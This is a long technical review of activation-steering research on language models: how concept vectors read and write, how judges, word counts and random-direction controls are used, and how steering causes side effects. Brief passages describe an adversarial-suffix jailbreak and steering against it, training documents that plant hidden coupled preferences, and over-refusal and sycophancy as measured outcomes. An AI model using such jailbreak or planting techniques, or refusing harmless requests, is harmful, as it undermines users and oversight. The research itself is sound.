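Researchers most often validate a concept vector by steering with it. If adding the vector makes the model write more about the concept, they infer that the vector represents the concept. Gangloff traces this inference to the intuition that people show they understand a concept by using it.

A vector that only makes certain words more likely could pass the same test. Suppose that "furious" has a probability of 0.1% at each token, and that the vector adds 3 to the word's score. The probability rises to about 2%, and the chance that the word appears at least once in 100 tokens rises from about 10% to 86%. Once the word appears, it becomes part of the context, and the model may continue with shouting and slammed doors. A judge would be right to call the text angry, even though the vector directly promoted only one word.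 Yuan and Vlachos found a similar problem with their vector, which seemed to repair a model's reasoning but mostly made it answer "contradiction".

Conversely, a vector may detect a concept well and have little effect on what the model writes. Reading and writing therefore need separate measurements.

### The direction that writes a name

Gangloff's writing vector is the direction that most raises the chance of a given word. After the last layer, the model scores each word by taking the dot product of the final activation and that word's output vector. A change at an earlier layer affects this score only through the layers in between, so predicting its effect requires knowing how those layers transform it.

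Gangloff estimates this with the *Jacobian lens*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. For a token at the chosen layer and the same or a later token at the last layer, the Jacobian gives the effect of a small change in each number of the first activation on each number of the second. The lens J is the average of these matrices over many texts and pairs of tokens, in this case from BBC news articles. The writing vector is the direction of

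w = Jᵀ(g ⊙ u)

Here u is the word's output vector, g is a list of weights the model applies just before scoring, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

For example, suppose activations have two numbers, with g = (1, 1) and u = (1, 0), so the word's score depends only on the first number of the final activation. If the later layers compute that number as half of the current first number plus twice the second, then w = (0.5, 2), and the word's score depends mostly on the second number at this layer. The logit lens skips the later layers and would give (1, 0).

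Gangloff compared 48 emotions with 136 mathematical concepts in two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The emotion vectors were closer to their writing vectors than the mathematical concept vectors were to theirs, even though the emotion texts never name their emotion. Many of the mathematical texts do name their concept, which should have brought the mathematical concept vectors closer to their writing vectors. The table gives cosines for single-token names and ranks for all names.

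| | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the writing vector, emotions (mean) | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Cosine with the writing vector, mathematics (median) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Typical size of the cosine between unrelated directions | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Rank of the name, emotions | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Rank of the name, mathematical concepts with an everyday name, such as "ring" | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
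| Rank of the name, other mathematical concepts | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Gangloff obtained the ranks by adding a concept vector while the model processed fixed texts, then sorting all tokens by how much their probability rose. The model wrote nothing in this test, so its own words could not amplify the effect. The name had a median rank of 1 with the writing vectors and ranked between 3,500 and 106,000 with random directions.

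Emotion vectors clearly favour the emotion's name, but they are more than vectors for that name. At a cosine of 0.09, less than 1% of an emotion vector's squared length lies along the name's writing vector. An emotion vector could still mostly track words if it favoured many at once, such as "rage", "shouted" and "slammed", because each word has its own writing vector.

Across 48 mathematical concepts, the cosine between the concept vector and the writing vector predicts the name's rank well, with a rank correlation of −0.75 in the smaller model and −0.85 in the larger one. A linear approximation explains why. With a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02, a concept vector must be 50 to 100 times as strong as the writing vector to raise the name's score equally, and the text becomes incoherent long before that. Emotion vectors need to be only 11 to 18 times as strong.

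Gangloff suggests the difference comes from what follows the reading position. Emotional texts differ in tone, which affects most of the words that could come next, whereas a mathematical text often continues with a connecting word that would suit any concept. Gangloff has not tested this explanation, but it is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that the best steering vectors come from positions where the model is about to produce the target.

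Writing vectors are poor at reading concepts. Gangloff looked for places in the 7B model's reasoning on mathematics problems where it first named a concept that the problem had not mentioned. The writing vector distinguished the position 64 tokens before the name from earlier parts of the same reasoning with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.53 for word counts. When Gangloff removed the writing vector from the activations of newly written tokens, the model used the word 33 to 41 percentage points less often than when another concept's writing vector was removed. The continuations still expressed the concept without using the word.

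### A change in the readout but not in the text

Gangloff also steered the models with the mathematical concept vectors. For each of twelve pairs of structures, the model wrote about a special case while Gangloff added the vector of the more general structure. The general structure's readout rose only when the added vector was 0.15 to 0.55 times the typical length of an activation in the 32B model, and 0.36 to 0.55 times in the 7B model. Weaker steering had no effect, and stronger steering made the text incoherent. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors had large effects on Claude's behaviour at a strength of 0.05 on the same scale, although the models and the measured effects differ too much for a direct comparison.

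Within the working range, steering mainly affected texts where the concept was already relevant. In the 7B model, the frequency of the general structure's name rose from 0.51 to 0.73 occurrences per 100 words. In answers to questions such as how many seconds there are in a week, the steered concept's name almost never appeared, with or without steering.

A language-model judge also compared the steered and unsteered answers to such questions. To check that the judge could detect a change, Gangloff inserted single sentences into unsteered answers. The judge's score below is the share of comparisons in which it picked the changed answer as more about the concept, minus the share in which it picked the original. The readout is in standard deviations.

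| Change to the answer | Change in readout | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence that names the concept | not given | +0.98 |
| One sentence about the concept that doesn't name it | +0.15 | +0.33 |
| One sentence about an unrelated concept | not given | +0.01 |
| Steering at strength 0.55 | +0.21 | 0.00 to +0.01 |

Steering moved the readout more than a real sentence about the concept did, yet the judge found no difference. Gangloff took the readout by running the finished text back through the model without steering, so something in the text must have changed. But the readout uses the same vector as the steering and will pick up whatever the vector adds to the text, whether or not it is the concept. So a higher readout after steering is poor evidence that the text is more about the concept.

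A sentence that named the concept counted three times as much toward the judge's score as one that didn't. On texts about the special case, a sentence that described the general structure without naming it lowered the score by 0.24, about as much as an unrelated sentence did (0.27). The judge was close to a name detector on those texts, so its failure to detect steering there is uninformative. If judges in other studies behave similarly, they will overrate vectors that write names.

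Steering too strongly can reveal that a vector promotes a style of writing rather than its concept. Gangloff built a second set of vectors by subtracting the average over generic mathematical texts instead of the average over all concepts. At a strength of 1.3, these vectors made the model write text in which 94% of the words were connectives, such as "So", "Therefore" and "Let". Random directions did not have this effect. The vectors for different concepts also pointed in similar directions, with average cosines of 0.68 to 0.79, because they shared a component for the style of a mathematical derivation. Subtracting the average over all concepts removes that component.

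### The words that emotion vectors favour

Sofroniew and colleagues list the words that score highest under the logit lens for twelve of their emotion vectors. For eight emotions, the top five include a form of the emotion's name. The exceptions are "calm", "sad", "afraid" and "surprised". The top words for "sad" include "grief", "tears", "lonely" and "crying", and the top five for "surprised" include "shock", the beginning of "stammer" and a Chinese character for shaking. The top words for "desperate" include "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate".

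Several of these words describe causes or signs of an emotion, so the vectors cover more than the emotion's name. But the logit lens translates every direction into words, so it can't show whether a vector also contains anything besides words.

Scherbakov and colleagues built vectors from the same stories in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and compared the top 20 favoured words for each concept. Two models' lists for the same concept had an average overlap of 0.028, or about one shared word, compared with 0.001 for different concepts. The relations between concepts were much more alike across models. A concept's cosine similarities with the other 1,035 concepts had a median rank correlation of 0.987 between models.

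If the vectors mainly represented words the models were about to write, we would expect more overlap. But some of the mismatch must come from word fragments and differences between the models' vocabularies. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared only English content words, they found a somewhat higher overlap of 0.055. The similar relations don't rule out a lexical explanation either, because all three models processed the same stories.

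A better test measures an outcome that involves no emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, such as formatting data into tables. They determined each choice by comparing Claude's scores for the answers "A" and "B", then converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Next, they steered Claude on the tokens that described half of the activities. The vector for "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the vector for "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities had started with equal ratings, Claude would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

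These vectors can't have worked by adding emotion words to the answer, because the answer was a single letter. They may have acted like an extra word in the prompt, as if "blissful" stood next to the activity. Zhu and Zhu's proof makes this plausible, because it shows that steering an existing token can imitate a new one. The result could also come from vectors that carry only pleasantness, not a particular emotion. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect on the ratings closely followed how well each vector's readout had predicted Claude's preferences without steering (r = 0.85), so in this case the readouts and the steering effects agreed.

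### A vector built from a guessing game

*AutoLexSteer* describes a method that builds vectors from word associations on purpose. The model must guess a word from clues, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" in one prompt and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury" in another. The researchers record the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the model would give its guess, and average the differences between paired activations over about 130 pairs. They remove clues that contain either answer, so the vector can't depend on the word "bank" in the input, but it could easily depend on "bank" as the word the model is about to produce.

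They compared the guessing-game vector with one made from the two words' input vectors, which no layer has processed. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B continued "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury for safekeeping". With the guessing-game vector it wrote "bank for safekeeping", and with the input-vector version it wrote "bank of the river". Over 15 target nouns, on sentences that normally lead to the other word, a judge gave the guessing-game vectors an average of 0.66 out of 2 and the input-vector versions 0.21.

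The example suggests that the guessing-game vector carries the financial sense of "bank", but a sentence about public reserves already favours that sense. A vector that merely promoted the word could therefore give the same continuation. The vector built from input vectors also made the text much less predictable in general, which may explain why the river appeared. The researchers used both vectors at the layer and strength that suited the guessing-game vector, although they report that no other setting helped.

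They then applied the method to behaviour. For refusal, the clues led to "refusal" on one side and "comply", "explain" or "roleplay" on the other. For honesty, they led to "honest" on one side and "sycophantic", "hedge" or "sidestep" on the other. The table compares these vectors with contrastive activation addition, for which Panickssery and colleagues use multiple-choice questions about the behaviour. Scores run from 0 to 2, and a high score in the second or fourth column means the model refused or disagreed when it shouldn't have.

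| | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests | Honesty about misleading claims | Disagreement with reasonable opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Guessing game | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

A model rarely uses the word "refusal" when it refuses, so making that word more likely cannot explain the result. The activation just before the guess must carry something more broadly related to refusing. This could be the concept or a set of words such as "sorry" and "cannot", since an answer that begins with such words usually continues as a refusal.

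The result also weakens the case for steering as a test. The vector's source prompts contained no harmful requests or refusals, yet it outperformed a vector built from questions about the behaviour. Nobody could tell from the scores alone which vector came from a word game. The researchers call these results preliminary. They tested the behaviours on one model and did not compare the vectors with random directions.

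### Scores and word counts

A steering score has to account for damage to the text as well as the presence of the concept. In *AxBench* (2025), a judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 in three separate passes: for expression of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

*AxBench* scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its ratings for the concept, relevance and fluency, so the score is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that repeats "furious" might get 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 0 for fluency, which gives a score of 0 instead of the ordinary average of 1.33. *AxBench* also chooses the steering strength on half of the instructions and reports results on the other half, so that a lucky choice of strength doesn't raise the score.

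Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B with 20 concept vectors on prompts in seven languages. At the two highest strengths, the judge found the intended concept in the answers for only one vector, "uses first-person", and those answers had collapsed into a repeated "I". That vector would have been the only success at those strengths if the answers had been scored on concept expression alone.

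However, the harmonic mean doesn't separate a concept from its name. *AxBench*'s detection tests include texts that use a concept's word in another sense, and a baseline that only counts words. Its steering score has no such check, so a fluent, relevant answer that merely mentions anger could score well. Researchers therefore also need to count words in the steered answers.

Scherbakov and colleagues did this for 20 concepts in Qwen3 8B. For each concept, they excluded common function words, picked the 20 words whose frequency in the concept's stories most exceeded their frequency elsewhere, and counted those words in the model's answers.

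| Steering strength | Share of concept words | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87% | not given |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

At the highest strength, a 100-word answer contains about four concept words, compared with two without steering, and the share of concept words rose for all 20 concepts. Steering therefore does make the model use more of a concept's characteristic vocabulary. But between strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, that share rose by two fifths while the steering score barely changed. Across concepts, the increase in concept words had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the steering score. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that using more of these words doesn't in itself improve a steered answer.

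That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the judge recognised the concept independently of the words. The steering score includes relevance and fluency, which fall as steering gets stronger, so it can stay flat while the concept rating and the word share rise together. A correlation with the concept rating alone would be more informative. With 20 concepts, a correlation of 0.36 is also compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one (roughly −0.1 to 0.7). Some of the extra concept words may be repetitions, since at the same strength and the model's best layer, about one in six answers had more than 30% repeated three-word sequences.

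Steering can also produce text that neither expresses the concept nor names it. In one example, Scherbakov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards calm and away from fear. When asked about the future, the model wrote that it was "excited to share" a vision of innovation. This answer is more cheerful than the unsteered one, but hardly calmer. To measure how much a judge relies on vocabulary, researchers could have it score each answer twice, once as written and once with the concept's characteristic words masked.

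### Random directions as a control

Any push on the activations can change what a model writes, so researchers compare a concept vector with random vectors of the same length. Scherbakov and colleagues used this control when they tested steering against a jailbreak that adds a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to a harmful request to make the model comply. In Qwen3 8B, steering against the safety-related concepts activated by the attack lowered the harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079. Random vectors lowered it to 0.377, about a third of that reduction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201 with the concept vectors and only to 0.332 with random vectors. An attacker optimises the string for particular activations, and in Qwen almost any disturbance seems to weaken it.

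Gangloff's judge scores would also have been misleading without the control. Subtracting the general structure's vector lowered the score by 0.18, but random directions lowered it by 0.11.

Random directions are a weak baseline, though. Scherbakov and colleagues pushed activations in Qwen3 8B along different directions and measured how the small network inside each layer responded. Around the tenth layer, this network cancelled about 34% of a push in a random direction, but only 19% of a push along a typical concept vector. A random vector of the same length therefore has less effect on the output. The vector of an unrelated concept, or one built from the same texts with shuffled labels, would be a harder test.

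The control also depends on how researchers set the strength. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, replace the fixed strength with one that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + (c · [h, 1]) d

Here d is the steering direction, c is a second vector trained on ten examples of the desired output, and [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 appended to allow for a constant. They tested the method on eleven tasks, such as translating, refusing unsafe requests and writing code in C++.

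With a fixed strength, directions from a probe achieved 51% to 74% accuracy, depending on the model, and random directions achieved 23% to 36%. With a trained strength, random directions reached 47% to 72%. In Qwen2.5 7B, random directions with a trained strength achieved 72.4%, compared with 65.1% for the probe's directions with a fixed strength. A random direction contains no information about the task, so that information must have come from training the strength. When researchers train the strength in this way, good steering is not evidence that the direction represents the concept.

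### Directions that steer but hardly read

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether directions that steer can detect the concept. Besides the probe's directions, they used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights, and ReFT, which trains one to its activations. LoRA steered better than the probe's directions at a fixed strength in all four models. To test detection, they projected the last token's activation onto each direction and fitted a classifier to the resulting number. The table gives the range of accuracy across models, where guessing would give about 50%.

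| Direction | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 93.0–97.2% | 97.9–99.4% |
| LoRA | 69.8–74.4% | 89.6–97.4% |
| ReFT | 68.2–73.8% | 88.8–96.2% |
| Random | 65.8–68.4% | 86.9–94.8% |
| A single neuron | 64.4–69.1% | 86.6–92.3% |

The LoRA and ReFT directions write the desired behaviour well but read it only slightly better than random directions do. This agrees with Gangloff's finding that vectors used for writing are poor at reading. But the comparison favours the probe, because Hsu and colleagues trained it to detect the same labels on similar prompts. In this set-up, LoRA and ReFT also each learn one vector that measures the activation and another that is added to it. Hsu and colleagues tested only the added vector, although the measuring vector is more likely to detect the concept.

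It may seem odd that a random direction can detect anything. Let r be the distance between the two classes' average activations, divided by the typical distance of an activation from its own class average. A random direction captures only a small part of the difference between the classes, but it also captures only a small part of the variation within them. If the scores follow normal distributions, the expected accuracy is

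1/2 + arctan(r/2) / π

For r = 1.2, this gives 67%, about the average in the table. Two sets of prompts that differ greatly in any respect are therefore partly separable along almost any direction, and the best of many layers can separate them well by chance. An accuracy of 90% at the best layer is weak evidence for a concept vector unless random directions do much worse.

The probe's accuracy of up to 99.4% also does not show that its directions represent concepts. In the C++ task, the positive prompts are requests for a solution in C++ and the negative ones are requests for a solution in Python, so a detector of the name "C++" would be just as accurate.

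### Looking for the concept's own feature

Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compares steering vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If a vector represents a concept, splitting it into these features should reveal the one for that concept. Shukla tried this with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model. In every combination of method and layer, the matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of the concepts, or about four. If an autoencoder has 16,000 features, a random choice of 20 would include the right one for about one concept in 950. After correction for testing 20 combinations, none of the results was significantly better than chance.

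Vectors computed by a formula seemed to match some features, but mostly those for formatting and syntax, as one would expect if the positive and negative texts differed in format. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most, yet they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Shukla concludes that how well a vector changes behaviour is separate from whether it represents the concept. Non-identifiability theory allows for this, since very different vectors can steer equally well.

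The low recovery rate is informative only if the autoencoder is a reliable reference, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. *AxBench* points out that nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an autoencoder against, and Scherbakov and colleagues cite growing evidence that autoencoders fail to find those features. A broad concept such as anger may also be spread over dozens of narrow features, none large enough to reach the top 20.

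The feature that responds to a concept may differ from the one that makes the model write about it, as Arad and colleagues found for individual words. A steering vector could then contain the feature that causes the writing, while Shukla's test looks for the one that responds to the concept. Arad and colleagues steer well with autoencoder features when they choose ones that affect the output, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also disputes *AxBench*'s conclusion that simple baselines outperform autoencoders.

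A positive control would show whether the test can succeed at all. A researcher could select texts on which a known feature is strongly active and similar texts on which it is inactive, then build a difference-of-means vector from the two sets. If the feature did not appear among that vector's top 20 features either, the low recovery rate would not be evidence against steering vectors.

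## Entangled axes: when moving one concept moves others

A vector that makes a model's answers more thorough may also make them more cautious or less friendly. To check for such side effects, researchers can compute the cosine between two concept vectors. They can also steer with one vector, then either record the change in another concept's readout or have a judge score behaviour they didn't mean to change. The cosine is the easiest to measure because it requires no steering, but it can disagree with the other two measurements.

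Suppose that steering towards thoroughness adds (1, 0) to the activations and steering towards admitting uncertainty adds (0, 1). The cosine between these steering vectors is 0. The vectors that best detect the two concepts may be different, such as (1, −0.5) for thoroughness and (0.5, 1) for admitting uncertainty. If each concept's readout is the dot product of the activations with its detection vector, steering towards thoroughness raises the uncertainty readout by 0.5, while steering towards admitting uncertainty lowers the thoroughness readout by 0.5. The cosine between the steering vectors can't predict both effects, because it is the same whichever concept is steered. The effect on behaviour may differ from the effect on the readout, since later layers can amplify or cancel the change.

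### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

The experiment started with a difference-of-means vector for each of 67 behaviours in three models and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. Each model was steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge rated every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. The side effect of one behaviour on another is the slope of the judge's score for the second behaviour as steering with the first behaviour's vector gets stronger.

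Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each vector. Most were modest, and the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions. When the two behaviours in a pair affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

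Many of these side effects are probably the same effect under different names. A single pattern, from terse to elaborate answers, explained about 64% of the variation in them. An elaborate answer is likely to score higher on several behaviours at once, including explanation and initiative. Length alone accounted for at most 19% of the effects, so the vectors did more than add words.

The next table compares ways of predicting a vector's side effects. Each figure is the average rank correlation between the predicted effects and those the judge measured, except in the last row, which gives the agreement between measurements on separate sets of prompts.

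| Basis of the prediction | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Forecast from unsteered text | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Change in readouts under steering | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Repeated measurement | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

For the forecast, Ong and colleagues fitted a matrix W that estimates how a change at the steered layer will look four or five layers later. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour. The forecast effect of steering vector v is

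(Wv) · r

which can differ when the two behaviours swap roles. Among the strongest forecast effects, it gave the right sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

For the third row, the researchers did steer the model, and they applied the probes to the actual change in activations. The ranking of the readouts still matched the ranking of the behavioural effects only roughly, even though the effects were reproducible and the researchers had excluded behaviours that the probes detected poorly in ordinary text. A probe that works on ordinary text can therefore predict the effects of steering poorly, possibly because steering puts the model in states that no prompt produces.

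The behavioural scores are also uncertain, because blind human ratings matched the judge model's ordering on only four of fifteen prominent behaviours. A second judge model agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but the two may agree because both respond to the same words.

### Overlap without effects, and effects without overlap

Overlapping vectors sometimes interfere less than their geometry suggests. In *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality steering, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, but steering towards nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

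In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately linked two preferences in a model. They trained Qwen3.5 9B on 1,000 documents about Acaciawl, an invented character that loves owls and acacia trees, mixed with ordinary web text. The model still almost never expressed either preference when asked about its favourite animal or tree. The researchers then built a vector for preferring owls from a contrast that included answers preferring other animals, such as eagles. At the best layer and strength, steering with this vector made the model name the acacia as its favourite tree in 60% of answers. It had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

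If overlapping directions had caused this, projecting the acacia direction out of the owl vector should have prevented it, but the acacia preference still reached 70%. With two other invented characters, the side effect fell only from 90% to 80% and from 70% to 60%. These are the best results over many layers and strengths, and each setting seems to have had only about ten answers, so the small differences mean little, but it is harder to dismiss that the effect persisted in all three cases.

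The model had learned from the documents that the two preferences go together, and it could use that association even when the steering vector contained nothing about acacias. It may also have been responding to words in its own answer. If steering makes the model mention owls while it discusses trees, having the word "owl" in the context may lead it to express the character's other traits. Comparing answers that mention owls with those that don't would help separate these explanations.

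### Scoring untargeted behaviour

*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared the side effects of five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Three of the methods use variants of a difference of means, one uses principal components, and one uses the reading technique of Zou and colleagues. The steering targets included hallucination and bias. The evaluation covered 17 datasets in seven areas, including reasoning, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattering the user or favouring a brand.

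If d is the change in the score on one dataset and n is the number of datasets outside the target, the entanglement score is

E = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Changes of 0, 0, 0 and 20 percentage points give a score of 10, although the average change is 5. Squaring gives extra weight to large changes, which makes sense for a safety test, but it also removes the signs, so an improvement counts as much as a decline of the same size.

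Social behaviours were the most vulnerable, degrading by up to 76%, but average entanglement in the most affected area was just over 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2%. Reasoning may look stable partly because its questions have fixed answers, whereas a judge rated social behaviours from free-text answers. But answers to political questions shifted considerably, even though those questions also had fixed options.

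The side effects depended on more than the target concept. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Llama, one method for reducing unsupported factual claims also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while another method increased them. If these side effects followed from the concept of hallucination, both methods should have changed contradictions in the same direction. The opposite results suggest that the difference comes from how the methods build or apply their vectors.

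For hallucination, the entanglement score also includes changes in the type of hallucination that the researchers weren't targeting, so a vector that reduced both types would look more entangled than one that reduced only the target type. For a researcher who wants a general vector for factual accuracy, reducing both types is a success.

### A shortcut that overlaps with the task

Some overlap is clearly an error. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (ACL 2026 Student Research Workshop), Singh added a formatting cue to a sentiment classification dataset by putting negative texts in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained without this cue, its accuracy on unaltered texts was 93.2%. When 99% of the training examples had the cue, its accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than guessing between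 two classes. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

Singh trained one probe for the task and another for the shortcut, and measured their overlap as the absolute cosine between their directions. A penalty during training discouraged this overlap. Separate runs with and without the penalty gave these results, again with the shortcut in 99% of the training examples:

| Shortcut | Model | Clean accuracy without penalty | With penalty |
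|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Words shared by two sentences | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Words shared by two sentences | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |

In the shared-words task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and may treat repeated words as evidence that it does. For capital letters, the penalty reduced the overlap in Llama from 0.28 to 0.07. For the speaker prefix, the overlap was already below 0.01 in both models, which would explain why the penalty didn't help.

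These results need replication. The penalty improved accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, and the plots meant to show other random seeds are labeled "illustrative". The explanation also fits some of Singh's other measurements poorly. In the runs that tracked overlap during training, the speaker prefix and the shared words had similar overlap in Llama, roughly 0.1 to 0.15.

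A model can also rely on a shortcut whose direction overlaps little with the concept's. The cosine between two probes measures only how similar their directions are, and how much a classifier uses each direction depends on its own weights. If sentiment and the speaker prefix have perpendicular directions, a classifier with weights (1, 1) on them still relies on both equally. In one set of runs, Llama did about 30 points worse when the speaker prefix was missing.

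### Concepts that should overlap

Perpendicular vectors would be wrong for human values, which Schwartz's psychological theory arranges in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) placed 20 values around the circle at intervals of 18 degrees. The predicted cosine between the vectors for values k steps apart is cos(18° × k), which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

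They built vectors with seven methods and compared the cosines with these predictions. Four methods start from differences between activations, and three train a vector directly to change the model's answers. The table gives rank correlations with the theory for Qwen3.5 9B.

| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
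| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Activations without a steering method | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Three methods trained on the answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The trained vectors steered towards their own values about as well as the other vectors did, so good steering is again weak evidence of what a vector represents. The best correlation with the theory is moderate. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, is too small because the 190 cosines come from only 20 vectors and aren't independent.

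As with Han and colleagues' value vectors, shared vocabulary could produce part of this circle. Abootorabi and colleagues still found the difference between the two kinds of method after paraphrasing every question and answer, but a paraphrase about status will usually keep some words for status. Some arguments also express several values, which could bring neighbouring vectors closer. When the researchers favoured examples with a single value label, the correlations fell but remained significant. Applying the same test to word counts would show how much of the circle comes from vocabulary.

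The cosines also depend on the researchers' decision to subtract the average of all 20 vectors before computing them. For example, the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine of 0.92, but if the average is (5, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Both cosines are correct, but the subtraction removes whatever is common to expressing any value, so the second cosine compares only how the values differ from that average.

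A similar adjustment affects the behavioural results. Abootorabi and colleagues report that vectors with better geometry strengthen compatible values and suppress opposing ones, after subtracting the average effect of each vector and the average change in each value. Suppose that steering towards power raises achievement by 10 points and universalism by 2, and the average to subtract is 6. The adjusted effects are +4 and −4, even though universalism rose. The results support a claim about relative effects, but a negative adjusted score doesn't show that the opposing value became weaker.

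Whether overlap is an error therefore depends on its cause. Thorough answers tend to be somewhat longer, but a thoroughness vector that also makes answers rude needs an explanation. A researcher could rebuild the vector from thorough and careless texts that are equally polite. If the rudeness disappears, it came from the source texts; otherwise, the model may link the two traits, as it linked owls with acacias after training.

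Removing all overlap between vectors can weaken steering. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that vectors for personality traits steered much less effectively when forced to be perpendicular, so it separates only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found a strong overlap between extraversion and openness, and reduced it by training the vectors one after another. These vectors combined better than independently trained ones. The two results are compatible if some of the overlap is interference and some reflects a real relationship between the traits.

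### The choice of opposite

Two vectors for the same word can overlap only partly because they have different opposites. Let the first number in an activation represent truthfulness and the second gentleness. Suppose that honest texts average (1, 0), deceptive texts (−1, 0) and tactful texts (0.5, 1). Then

honesty − deception = (2, 0)

honesty − tact = (0.5, −1)

The cosine between these vectors is 0.45. A text that is both truthful and gentle, with activation (1, 1), projects to 1 on the first vector and −0.45 on the second. Both vectors could be labeled "honesty", but the second mostly measures bluntness.

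Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the average over many emotions. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that this makes the result depend on which emotions are in the set, so they pair each concept with an antagonist instead. If most emotions in the set are unpleasant, a vector for calm will largely measure pleasantness. Contrasting calm with anxiety gives a more specific axis, but pleasantness may still contribute because anxiety is unpleasant.

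Defining an axis by a concept and its opposite also changes what a high score means. On an axis from anxiety to calm, a text can score higher because it is calmer or because it is less anxious, and a dull text about tax forms may be neither calm nor anxious. A researcher could compare the anxious and calm stories with neutral ones to find out whether a score reflects more calm or less anxiety. Scherbakov and colleagues add that a large readout can come from a nearby or correlated direction.

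### Taking a steering vector apart

A researcher can try to split a finished vector into its parts instead of choosing a better opposite in advance. Hiramatsu and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder trained on differences between paired activations. Their vector contrasts answers about medical research with answers to general instructions.

The autoencoder had only 16 features and used about four for each difference. It added no constant term, so it rebuilt every difference as a sum of feature directions with non-negative weights. To interpret a direction, the researchers steered with it and asked a judge what had changed. Other judges discarded directions that were irrelevant, duplicated another or had an inaccurate description.

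Hiramatsu and colleagues measured the purity of each remaining direction in two ways. They steered the model on 128 instructions, and for each one a judge named the most prominent concept that steering had added. They converted these names into vectors with a text-embedding model, and the purity score is the average cosine between those vectors. For the second measure, they subtracted the embedding of each unsteered answer from that of the steered answer, then averaged the cosines between these differences.

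On the first measure, the undivided medical vectors scored 0.14 to 0.21, depending on the model and layer, and their parts averaged 0.33 to 0.46, so the parts had more consistent effects. Some of this improvement came from the filtering, because unprocessed differences also became more consistent when filtered in the same way. The autoencoder still did better in most settings.

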